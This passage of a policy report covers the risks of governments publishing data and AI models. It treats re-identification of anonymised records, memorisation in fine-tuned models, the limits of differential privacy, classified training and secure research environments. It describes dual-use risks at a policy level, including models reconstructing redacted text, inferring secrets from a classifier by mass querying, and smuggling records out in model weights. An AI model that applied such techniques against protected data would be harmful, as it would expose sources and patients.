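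Travel records are more dangerous for individuals. After CIA officers seized the cleric Abu Omar in Milan in 2003, Italian police reconstructed the operation from mobile phone logs and hotel records, and a court later convicted 23 Americans in their absence. The police had legal powers to demand those records, but if a government published detailed travel claims with the names removed, a foreign intelligence service could look for the same patterns without such powers.

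A staff list can also expose people who are missing from it. In 2015 US officials said hackers had stolen personnel files on millions of federal employees, and privately blamed China. The CIA then reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing. The stolen files covered State Department staff, so a supposed embassy diplomat who did not appear in them probably worked for another agency. Releasing one department's staff directory could expose people in the same way.

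Procurement records reveal what an agency is interested in. Suppose an agency that normally hires Spanish and Arabic interpreters advertises for 30 speakers of a language used in one small border region. The notice contains nothing secret, and companies need to see it to bid, but a model that read every notice each day would quickly spot the change. Officials can reduce the risk by buying such services through a larger contract that covers many languages, which is better than trying to hide the notice later.

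Banks send the Treasury millions of suspicious activity reports, and US law forbids them to tell the customer. Publishing the reports could warn suspects and expose the bank employees who flagged them. Removing the names would protect people's identities but leave a large collection of transactions that experienced staff found suspicious. A developer could use it to train a model that detects money laundering or one that designs payments to look innocent. Because the data could serve either purpose, it belongs under controlled access even if no customer can be identified.

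### Redactions and the limits of intelligence policy

Agencies release many intelligence documents with the secret passages blacked out. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warns that language models are well suited to guessing the blacked-out text, since predicting missing words is close to what they learn to do. A black box shows the length of the hidden text, and the sentences around it narrow down the meaning. A foreign service could fine-tune a model on leaked and stolen documents, then use it to suggest likely words to a human analyst. Pairs of redacted and full versions of the same document would be especially useful for training.

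Klein, who once chaired the US government's privacy oversight board, gives no measured success rate, so the size of this risk is unknown. An agency could measure it by taking documents whose redactions it has since lifted, making sure the model has not seen the full versions, and counting how often the model recovers the hidden words. Klein recommends stress tests of this general kind before release. He also suggests replacing black boxes in new documents with a short description in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, which hides the length of the missing text. He opposes a drastic cut in transparency because intelligence agencies depend on public trust.

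Current policy deals mostly with what the intelligence agencies do with their own data. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) reports unresolved governance problems at every stage of the intelligence data life cycle, including problems with privacy, civil liberties, data integrity and responsible use of AI. A 2024 framework sets rules for how agencies handle personal information they buy from companies. Neither the intelligence agencies' data strategy nor that framework seems to make anyone responsible for checking a transport or procurement dataset for signs of intelligence activity before another department publishes it. That department's staff do not know what the intelligence agencies are doing, and the agencies may be reluctant to explain an objection because the objection would reveal an interest.

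Releasing intelligence records most endangers human sources, who may face prison or death, followed by the officers who work with them. The danger can last for decades and extend to their families. Intelligence methods usually stay sensitive until newer systems replace them. In 1995 the United States released more than 800,000 spy satellite images from the 1960s and early 1970s, which archaeologists and glacier researchers now use. Information about a target may stop being sensitive when the operation ends, although governments can resent old surveillance for a long time. An agency could therefore set a release date for most imagery and procurement data, but it should not set one for records that could identify a source.

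### Personal records without names

Governments hold health records, genomes, tax returns and benefit claims on a scale that few companies can match, and people usually can't refuse to provide them. US law protects identifiable records well. Officials who disclose a tax return without authority can go to prison, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share files on individuals. The uncertain cases are records that agencies consider anonymous.

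Health agencies often follow a federal privacy rule that treats a record as de-identified once they have removed 18 types of detail, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't require agencies to check what an outsider could find out. A few ordinary facts left in a record can identify someone if only one person matches them all, and AI agents can now search for that person cheaply.

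In August 2016, Australia's health department openly published about 30 years of medical billing records for a 10 per cent sample of the population, some 2.9 million people, with the identity numbers encrypted. Within weeks, researchers at the University of Melbourne worked out how to recover the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file down. The following year, the researchers showed that a few publicly known facts, such as the dates of operations or childbirth, could identify individual patients, including public figures. This did not require breaking any encryption, because the patients' histories were distinctive enough to identify them.

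Tax law is stricter, allowing agencies to publish tax data only in a form that does not identify a taxpayer "directly or indirectly". Whether a file meets that standard depends on the tools and other datasets available to outsiders, so a sample that was anonymous in 2015 may no longer be.

Genomes are worse, because they identify both people and their relatives. First cousins share on average one eighth of their DNA by descent, and third cousins share 1/128, which is often enough for a laboratory to detect. In 2018 Californian police found the serial murderer known as the Golden State Killer through distant relatives who had put their DNA on a public genealogy site, though he had never uploaded his own. A government that published volunteers' genomes would therefore expose many people who never volunteered. Removing more of the sequence makes the data less identifying but also less useful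 for medicine. Models trained on genomes raise similar problems.

### The bulk data transfer rule

Since 8 April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", which the rule as issued listed as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. US companies and individuals may not sell bulk data to buyers in those countries or to people those countries control, or make deals that give such buyers or people access to bulk human genetic data. The rule allows certain employment, supplier and investment agreements if the company meets security requirements. Anyone selling the data to other foreign buyers must include a contract term that forbids passing it on to a country of concern.

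| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological profiles, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

Sellers must count everything they supplied over the previous 12 months, so they can't avoid a limit by splitting one sale into many. The rule sets no minimum amount for government-related data, which means precise locations in listed sensitive areas and data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent federal staff. It also covers data that a company has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted, which makes it much more realistic on this point than the health privacy standard.

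But the rule mostly does not apply to government publication. It exempts the government's official business, and its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data lawfully available to the public from government records. Suppose an agency holds 50,000 de-identified health records. A US company that sold the same records to a Chinese buyer would break the rule. If the agency posted them on Data.gov, the buyer could download them free, and the company could then legally pass on its own copy. The thresholds are still a useful guide for agencies. An agency should not publish a file that an American company may not sell to a hostile state unless it has a very good reason, and there is probably no such reason for individual-level health or genetic data.

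Foreign governments collect open data. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Open-Source Datasets* describes a Chinese database of influential people abroad that included family links, academic articles and large numbers of public employees' records. It also mentions open datasets on New York City's civil servants. It cites no study for its claim that AI is highly effective at re-identifying people, though the recent experiments with agents support the claim. Some of its examples are weak. China would learn little from Netflix ratings that it could not get from a market research firm. A list of civil servants is more useful because it would help China choose whom to approach.

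Earlier data thefts make removing names from health or benefits files a weaker protection, because the thieves can match the anonymous records to names and addresses they already hold. The 2015 theft of personnel files included background investigations of about 21.5 million people, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with stealing the records of some 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Another open file may add little to what foreign services have on basic facts such as names and birth dates, but it can also reveal an illness or a debt, which is the kind of information a recruiter or blackmailer wants.

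When personal records leak, the people in them bear most of the harm. An employer might learn of a psychiatric diagnosis, or a violent former partner might trace someone through the place where they collect a benefit. A leak can also harm people whose records weren't in it, if patients become less honest with doctors or families stop claiming help they need.

Personal records lose their sensitivity at different rates. An address or a bank balance may be out of date in a few years, while a diagnosis can matter for a lifetime. The US government releases individual census returns after 72 years, and published those from 1950 in 2022. That delay suits data that mainly concern the people named, but no comparable delay would suit genomes, because the great-grandchildren of today's volunteers will have inherited part of the same sequence.

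## Models trained on restricted data

An agency that withholds genomes, warhead test data or patient files from the public may still train a model on them, and must then decide who may have the model. Existing rules are of limited help because they were written for documents and databases, not model weights. If the agency published the weights, outsiders might be able to extract some of the original records. They might also use the model for the harmful purposes that made the data sensitive, without recovering any records, and measures that prevent recovery do almost nothing to reduce this second risk.

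### How much a model memorises

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether the model continues it word for word. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) ran this test on small language models fine-tuned on a million short passages at a time. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. The rates below are for a model with 1.4 billion weights.

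| Fine-tuning data | Memorised passages per million |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 150 |
| Old books | 530 |
| Mathematical web pages | 3,100 |
| Computer code | 25,600 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 40,900 |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 45,900 |

The model and training settings were the same in every row, yet the rate for emails was about 300 times the rate for web pages. So an agency can't rely on a general figure from the research literature and has to test its own data.

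Repetition explains much of the difference. Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages usually shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning set than other passages that were equally easy for the model to learn. Company emails repeat headers and disclaimers, and government case files are at least as repetitive.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between 1 and 50 times, and counted how many each fine-tuned model reproduced. One model reproduced 16 per cent of the details that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Another reproduced almost none at ten appearances and 62 per cent at fifty. To rule out that some details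 were easier to learn, they also repeated the same 50 details at different frequencies in one model. Recovery rose from zero at one appearance to 90 per cent at ten.

For a health service, this means a patient who came in once is probably fairly safe, but a chronically ill patient with forty visits on file is not. Deleting exact duplicates would not fully solve the problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model research, describes evidence that models can memorize text by piecing it together from passages that only partly overlap.

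Larger models memorise more. Across five versions of one model family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, Borkar and colleagues found that memorisation grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. A model 28 times as large would memorise roughly 4 to 16 times as much. The largest version had memorised almost everything that the smallest had. Memorisation also depends on factors other than size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports rates that vary widely between model families, up to nearly 10 per cent for a model of computer code, and finds that a more capable model does not always memorise more.

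Agencies will mostly fine-tune existing models on small specialised datasets, which is a risky way to use sensitive data. Developers tend to run through a small dataset several times, which probably has much the same effect as repeating every record. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change a model's weights cause more memorisation than methods that learn only a set of extra inputs, and that the difference grows with model size.

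An agency can reduce memorisation by removing risky passages before it fine-tunes a model. Borkar and colleagues built a program that predicts which passages a model will memorise, using only measurements from the model before fine-tuning. When they removed the tenth of the data that the program rated riskiest, the memorisation rate for computer code fell from 3.7 to 1.9 per cent, and the rates for web pages and old books fell to zero. Removing a random tenth changed little. The models fine-tuned on the reduced data scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general tests.

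A low score on these tests is still weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. The word-for-word test misses facts that a model rephrases, and a model may reveal a record in response to a question the testers didn't ask. Noor and colleagues also checked whether standard statistical measures of privacy could predict which planted details a model would reproduce. The best measure scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

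### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, replaces testing with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

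Adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the agency chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. A second term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without Anna's medical record would have a 1 per cent chance of correctly guessing her diagnosis. The table gives the highest chance the guarantee allows if her record is in the training data, ignoring δ.

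| ε | Multiplier e^ε | Highest chance of naming her diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

In the last row, 148 times 1 per cent is more than 100 per cent, so the limit comes from applying the inequality to the chance that the model gets Anna's diagnosis wrong. An epsilon of 1 or 2 gives her a meaningful formal guarantee. Developers often use values around 5 and still call the result private, although the formal guarantee at that level is almost empty.

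Developers enforce the limit by changing the training step. Ordinary training shifts the weights according to the average error on a batch of examples. The private version calculates the shift that each example asks for and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length C, so no single record can push the weights very far. It then adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides whether any one push was there:

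w_new = w − η × (sum of the shortened gradients + noise) / B

Here η is the step size, as before, and B is the batch size. The noise hides individual records but also makes everything else harder for the model to learn.

In 2025, Google built the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which used an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers detected no memorisation in a test on about a million samples of the training data, while every comparable model trained without differential privacy showed some. The private model answered 11 per cent of the questions on a general-knowledge quiz correctly, against 40 per cent for a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. The researchers estimate that private training yields models about as useful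 as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy is cheaper but also reduces accuracy. In the experiment with planted contact details, Noor and colleagues used an epsilon of 5 and recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts across four models. However, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one model's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent, where guessing would score about 33. The best of the four fell from 87 to 74 per cent. Noor and colleagues also tried capping the size of the gradients without adding noise. This preserved accuracy, but some models still reproduced the planted details once they had appeared often enough in the training data.

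Their zero result is much better than the guarantee at epsilon 5 requires, so it depends on the attacks they tried. They warn that it does not prove recovery is impossible. An agency might reasonably accept such evidence for a model on its own servers, which it can take down, but not for weights it publishes.

Models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about AI products that were newer than its original training data, then had it write articles about the same products. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct. With an epsilon of 8, 31.6 per cent were correct, slightly below the 32.9 per cent for a model that had never seen the articles. That last difference may be chance,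 but the private fine-tuning had evidently taught the model very little about these products. A hospital would need to consider this before using such a model to write discharge notes.

### Secrets spread over many records

The limit on one record weakens quickly when the same fact appears in several records. If k records reveal the same fact, the multiplier becomes e^(kε). With an epsilon of 2 and ten records, it is e^20, or about 485 million, which rules out nothing. Sinha and colleagues note that their guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, and that a few sources could contribute the same document up to seven times. For a document that appears seven times, the multiplier is e^14, or about 1.2 million.

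Better engineering will not fix this flaw. Statisticians want differential privacy to hide each person while preserving what the population has in common, because otherwise the data would be useless. But some government secrets are things that the records have in common. In the earlier example of a plant that makes 250 shipments of 40 kilograms in a year, differential privacy can hide whether any one shipment took place. Removing one shipment changes the annual total by only 0.4 per cent, so a model can learn the secret total and still satisfy the guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy learns a fact only if the fact recurs several times, so the facts it learns tend to be those that many records share.

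In principle, an agency could treat everything about one plant as a single record and add enough noise to hide it. That works if there are thousands of similar plants, but if there are only twelve, the noise needed to hide one would also obscure whatever the model could learn from the other eleven.

A privacy guarantee for each volunteer only partly protects genomic data. It limits what the model reveals as a result of that person's participation, but a rare variant that runs through a family may appear in the data twenty times, and the model can learn it from the volunteer's relatives.

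### Abilities without records

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 50,000 unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. It uses differential privacy with a strict epsilon, and tests show that nobody can recover any of the measurements. The model may still predict whether a mutation that no one has ever made would help the virus spread. This ability is more dangerous than the individual measurements, and differential privacy leaves it largely intact because the method is designed to preserve the general patterns that make such predictions possible.

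Governments have long restricted many simulation codes because of what users can compute with them, even though the codes contain physical equations and few records of real events. The best-known example is MCNP, a Los Alamos National Laboratory program that simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Reactor designers, hospital physicists and weapons scientists all need these calculations.

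MCNP is unclassified, but US export controls apply, and users must get it from a centre at Oak Ridge, which licenses it to individuals who may not pass it on. The centre treats the source code, which a user could modify, separately from the executable program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires people who want its reactor safety codes to sign agreements not to pass them on. The codes that simulate whole warheads are classified, and outsiders cannot get them.

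This arrangement has two features worth copying. The restriction depends on what the software can do, whatever data went into writing it, and reviewers judge the results separately, so scientists publish papers with MCNP calculations every year while the code stays under licence. Substitutes have weakened the restriction, though. Geant4, from a collaboration based around the CERN physics laboratory, and OpenMC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are free to download and do many of the same calculations. MCNP's remaining advantage is largely its decades of checking against experiments, which still helps beginners who can't tell when a result is wrong.

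A licensed user can get around a code's licence by training a small network on the code's output and publishing the network instead. Such a network, called a surrogate, contains none of the code and may be much faster, but it is reliable only for problems similar to those in its training data. An agency that licenses a code should therefore say in the licence whether users may publish surrogates, and should apply the same rule to its own staff. Export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has lawfully published, so publishing a surrogate of a controlled code could permanently put the code's capabilities outside those rules.

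### The Pentagon's plan for classified training

Until 2026, commercial language models in classified US systems could process secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the company's model would be trained in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

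When a model only reads a document, the system around it can check whether the user is cleared for that document. Once the model has been trained on it, there is no separate document to check. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises a related objection from Aalok Mehta, who has led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. Mehta worried that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that they were not cleared to see. Mehta did not expect the information to reach the public, since the models would be for military use only.

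Labelling the model Secret would not resolve Mehta's objection, because access to intelligence also depends on whether a person needs it for their work. Suppose 2,000 people may see reports from one programme, 1,500 from a second and 500 from a third, but only 40 may see all three. Strictly, a model trained on all three sets is suitable only for those 40. The department could train a separate model for each programme, which would cost more and lose the connections between programmes that make joint training attractive, or it could accept some leakage among cleared staff.

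The plan says who owns the data, but the retrained weights are a different asset, a company's product trained further on secret government data. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, were of a type exempt from federal purchasing rules. Rights in the weights therefore depend largely on what each company negotiated. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring intellectual property in military AI as conflicted. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the contract documents through a FOIA lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. A sensible contract would let the government keep and run the retrained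 model after the company leaves, and would forbid the company to take the weights or anything derived from them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how training a model on restricted data can make it harder to replace. After the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use, the department began moving its classified work to other companies' models. In September 2026, a senior official said that about 90 per cent had moved and that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing a model that only reads documents takes months. If the department had trained the model on its own secrets, it would also have had to repeat the training with a new supplier and either guard the old weights or destroy them.

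Developments since March mostly concern running models, and none confirms that classified training has begun. In May the department cleared seven companies, not including Anthropic, to put models on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The version of ChatGPT that military staff received in September can handle controlled unclassified information but is not trained on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

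If the Pentagon's pilot of AI-assisted classification succeeds, Lawrence reports, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Lawrence also notes that faster declassification could worsen the mosaic effect. Even if the system only ever answered "Secret" or "Unclassified", someone who could submit thousands of invented sentences would soon learn what officials were trying to protect.

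### The NIH rule on genomic models

The clearest existing rule on the status of a trained model covers the NIH's controlled human genomic data. In March 2025 the NIH told scientists who use this data that they may train generative models for approved research, but may not share the models or their parameters outside the approved project or keep them after it ends. The rule treats a model much like a copy of the data because a generative model of DNA might reproduce parts of a participant's genome.

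A rule against sharing models trained on restricted data protects participants well, but it hinders science because another laboratory that wants to check a result has to apply for the same data and train the model again. The rule also applies however the model was trained, so a network trained with strict differential privacy (a low epsilon) and no detectable memorisation is treated the same as one that can reproduce its training data.

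The NIH faced a similar problem in 2008, when geneticists showed that anyone who had a person's DNA could often tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. The NIH quickly moved such averages behind controlled access. Ten years later, after weighing the small risk to participants against the value to research, it reopened most of them but kept the restriction for sensitive groups. A reversible restriction was a reasonable response to a new risk then, and it is reasonable for models now, provided the agency eventually goes back and measures the risk.

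### Three ways to decide a model's status

One position is that a model inherits the highest marking of anything in its training data. This resembles the rule for documents under the current executive order, which requires anyone who restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", to carry over the markings. The model rule is easy to apply and needs no testing, so no one can get around it by choosing favorable tests. It also encourages agencies to keep sensitive and harmless data apart, because a few Secret files would restrict the whole model.

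But the inherited marking can be too low. If every input is unclassified, the model is marked unclassified too, even if it can find missile silos whose locations are secret. The keystone principle was meant to prevent this mistake with documents, but training makes it easier to make, since a reviewer who checks every file will find nothing wrong.

Another position is to judge the model on its outputs, as agencies judge a report that draws on secret sources but contains none of them. Reviewers can read a whole report, but they can't check every answer a model could give. If testers ask 10,000 varied questions and see no secret, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the model leaks secrets in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 answers. At a million questions a day, that could still mean up to about 300 leaks a day. Hostile users would also choose their questions more carefully than the testers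 did. Judging outputs makes sense when the agency runs the model itself and can check answers before users see them, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model and get outputs that no reviewer saw.

The remaining position is to judge a model by its measured uplift. This rule would block release of the silo finder, whatever the markings on its training data, and allow release of a model whose abilities anyone can already download. For the results to be valid for open weights, the testers have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would before they measure it. Even then, they can only measure abilities they think to test for.

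Uplift is also the wrong measure of harm for some secrets. A model that names an informant could get that person killed, even though it may be no better than a public model at any harmful task. The table applies the positions to four hypothetical models.

| Model | Highest marking | Outputs | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds missile silos, trained on unclassified labelled photographs | Release | Withhold, if reviewers try the right images | Withhold |
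| Translates a rare language, fine-tuned partly on Secret cables | Withhold | Release, if no cable text appears in tests | Release |
| Predicts heart disease, trained on patient files with an epsilon of 1 per patient | Withhold | Release | Release |
| Imitates a licensed reactor code | Same controls as the code | Release, since scientists publish such results | Depends on what open codes can do |

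The highest-marking rule gives the wrong answer for the silo finder. The other two rules would release the translation model, which might have memorised a source's name from a cable that the testers never thought to ask about. The heart disease model seems safe to release, and a strict marking rule would withhold it for little benefit.

The inherited marking works best as a starting point. An agency could lower it if it has good evidence that the model leaks little, ideally a small epsilon with the right unit of protection, and if tests find little uplift. It should raise the marking whenever uplift is large, even if every training file was public. For Restricted Data and data that could get someone killed, an agency should never lower the marking on test results alone, because a clean test cannot prove that the weights hold no secret. The agency can retrain the translation model in the table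 without the cables and publish that version.

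## Giving access without publishing

An agency that decides against publishing a dataset can still let outsiders work with it. This controlled access meets some of the aims of people who support open release. It does well at letting anyone check a result, partly lets people outside government ask their own questions, and does badly at ensuring that copies exist that nobody can withdraw.

### From application to checked results

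Health services have the most experience with secure research environments. OpenSAFELY covers the family-doctor records of more than 99 per cent of people in England, and the SAIL Databank holds records from Wales. In the United States, the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C), run by the NIH centre NCATS, holds hospital records gathered for COVID-19 research. Such environments usually follow the Five Safes, a checklist covering people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

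Checks on people and projects come first. A SAIL applicant agrees the project's scope with staff, finds funding and takes a training course. An independent panel then gives its decision in about 12 weeks, according to SAIL Databank's *Apply to work with the data*. NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) describes a longer process. The researcher's institution signs an agreement, and the researcher submits ethics documents and a precise definition of the patients needed. Hospitals that have asked to review requests then have 30 days to withhold their records, and those that don't reply are taken to consent. An NIH committee makes the final decision. Approval lasts one year and can be renewed twice.

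Approved researchers get only the records their project needs. NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) describes keeping the raw hospital files in a separate system that researchers cannot enter.

N3C users analyse patient-level records in an online workspace but cannot download them, whereas OpenSAFELY users never see patient records, as Nab, Schaffer and colleagues explain in *OpenSAFELY* (2024). OpenSAFELY users write their code using program-generated dummy data with the same structure as the real dataset, then submit it through a website. The software runs the code on the patient records and adds every line to a public log. Users see only the resulting tables and graphs.

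Finally, staff check whatever the researcher wants to take out. NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026) forbids exporting patient-level rows or any table with a count below 20, and says reviews usually take three to seven working days.

These systems support research at a useful scale. OpenSAFELY (2026) reports that analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects by spring 2026. N3C had 1,034 projects before its recent rebuilding. Around 2021, MediWales credited SAIL with more than 1,300 approved researchers and 500 publications.

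### What open release still offers

OpenSAFELY arguably lets others check results better than open data does. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 papers completed on the platform by January 2024 had published code, compared with under 0.5 per cent of medical research generally. Anyone can rerun that code on dummy data, but running it on the real records requires approval.

Researchers who have only a hunch are harder to accommodate. Dummy data do not reproduce the relationships between variables, and Nab and colleagues concede that researchers cannot use them to find out whether a study is feasible. Since 2026 NHS England has also charged £25,000 per project, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). N3C is free to approved researchers, but in both systems an official decides which questions researchers may study.

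N3C also shows how easily controlled access can disappear. It went offline on 27 September 2025 while the US health department renegotiated payment terms with its technology suppliers, and it reopened to existing users in early 2026. Researchers had to resubmit their projects and adapt their code. NCATS kept two releases available and archived more than 190 others, so many scientists can no longer rerun an analysis on the version they originally used. Volunteers had copied the HIFLD Open map portal before it closed, but nobody could lawfully do that with N3C. A second operator holding its own copy would reduce this risk but give thieves another target.

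### Training AI models inside the environment

Secure workspaces can already be used to train specialised models. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of models trained on structured health records, estimates that the work took about 1,400 computing hours on one server with four high-end graphics chips. Training a large general model takes thousands of such chips. N3C's interactive workspaces each run on a single machine, and access to high-performance computing needs a separate agreement. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that large training runs would need special clusters or partnerships with the biggest cloud companies.

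Money can solve that problem, but the Five Safes are a poor fit for general-purpose training. A safe project has a stated purpose and uses only the data it needs, while a developer pretraining a model wants as much data as possible for uses that aren't yet known. OpenSAFELY's database also leaves out free text, which a language model would learn most from.

Checking outputs is even harder. A reviewer can read a table of 200 numbers, but a model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. That is enough to hold about 245 characters on each of 57 million patients. A researcher could write training code that deliberately hides records in the weights, or could export some by accident.

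Secure data environments are starting to develop checks for models. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (2026), Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues argue that traditional disclosure checks are inadequate for machine learning. They make 28 recommendations, covering a project from its design to the model's release, which are stricter where an attack is more likely or a leak would do more harm. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) requires two tests before a model can leave the environment. Software first checks for training choices that encourage memorisation, then simulates attacks on the finished model. Staff then decide whether to release the model, return it for changes or refuse release.

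These tests check for patients' details and would miss a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid exporting the raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard biological data. A company could train a model inside the environment and take away approved results, but it could not add what the model had learned to its own product.

Public consent also limits this approach. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people inside NHS England's secure environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI*, the model stays there, and the companies that supply the computing cannot see the data, the model or its outputs. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England still paused the project in 2025, after doctors' organisations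 objected that they had not known it was using family-doctor data collected for COVID-19 research. They objected to the purpose the data was used for, which the security arrangements did not address.

### Controls for biological data and models

Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, the type of control changes between BDL-2 and BDL-3. Approved users can download BDL-1 and BDL-2 data, so the controls at those levels mostly help the provider trace misuse. For BDL-1, Bloomfield and colleagues propose logs, download limits and software that flags odd behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and watermarks.

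DNA has several spellings for most of the building blocks of proteins, so a provider can watermark genetic data by giving each customer a slightly different spelling of the same gene. The provider can then identify the source of a leaked copy. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such marks are hard to preserve through editing. Translating the DNA into protein sequences, which protein models train on, would erase watermarks based on spelling.

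BDL-3 and BDL-4 data stay in a secure research environment, where the provider would also plant decoys that no honest project should need, such as the record of a protein that could not fold. The provider would monitor users' typing patterns at BDL-3 and use facial recognition at BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues also list confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data even from the system's administrators, but they say that keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

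The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a matching scheme for models in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four risk levels and distinguishes between giving people the whole model and letting them use it through a hosted service, where the weights stay on the provider's computers.

| Risk level and example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use the hosted version |
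|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: general protein or DNA model, not validated in the laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4: trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

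Hosting lowers the checks on users by one level because the provider can log requests, refuse some and cut people off. A hosted model can also be more accessible than an open one for scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a model themselves.

The framework is stricter than current practice for general DNA models. These would be at level 2, so developers could not simply post the weights, as Evo 2's developers did. But it is looser in letting a user with a suitable project receive a whole level 4 model under a licence that forbids sharing. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could keep such weights on protected machines but do not require it. For models trained on a government's unpublished measurements, the ban on exporting weights seems the better rule, since a licence cannot undo a leak. Carter and Butchello also treat new experimental data as a reason to raise a model's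 level.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that checking a user's identity costs under $2. Hosting and continuing review cost far more, and access rules tend to favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones. Some experts Carter and Butchello interviewed doubted that foreign scientists would use a platform run by the US government.

### Coarser, delayed and synthetic data

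Agencies that cannot afford a secure environment often alter the data instead, and the cheapest way is to make the data less precise. According to NCATS's *N3C Enclave Data Overview*, N3C's middle tier has shifted treatment dates and postcodes cut to their first three digits, or deleted where fewer than 20,000 people live.

Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves the gaps between visits. Suppose a file covers 2,000,000 patients and any particular gap fits 1 in 300 of them. Someone who knows two gaps in a neighbour's history can narrow the file to about 22 patients (2,000,000 × 1/300 × 1/300), and a third gap cuts the expected number of chance matches to 0.07. Shifting each date separately would prevent this but ruin studies of how long treatments take to work. Coarse locations and dates also rule out research on heatwaves or local pollution. An agency should publish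 only one coarse version, because outsiders can combine two to recover detail that each hides.

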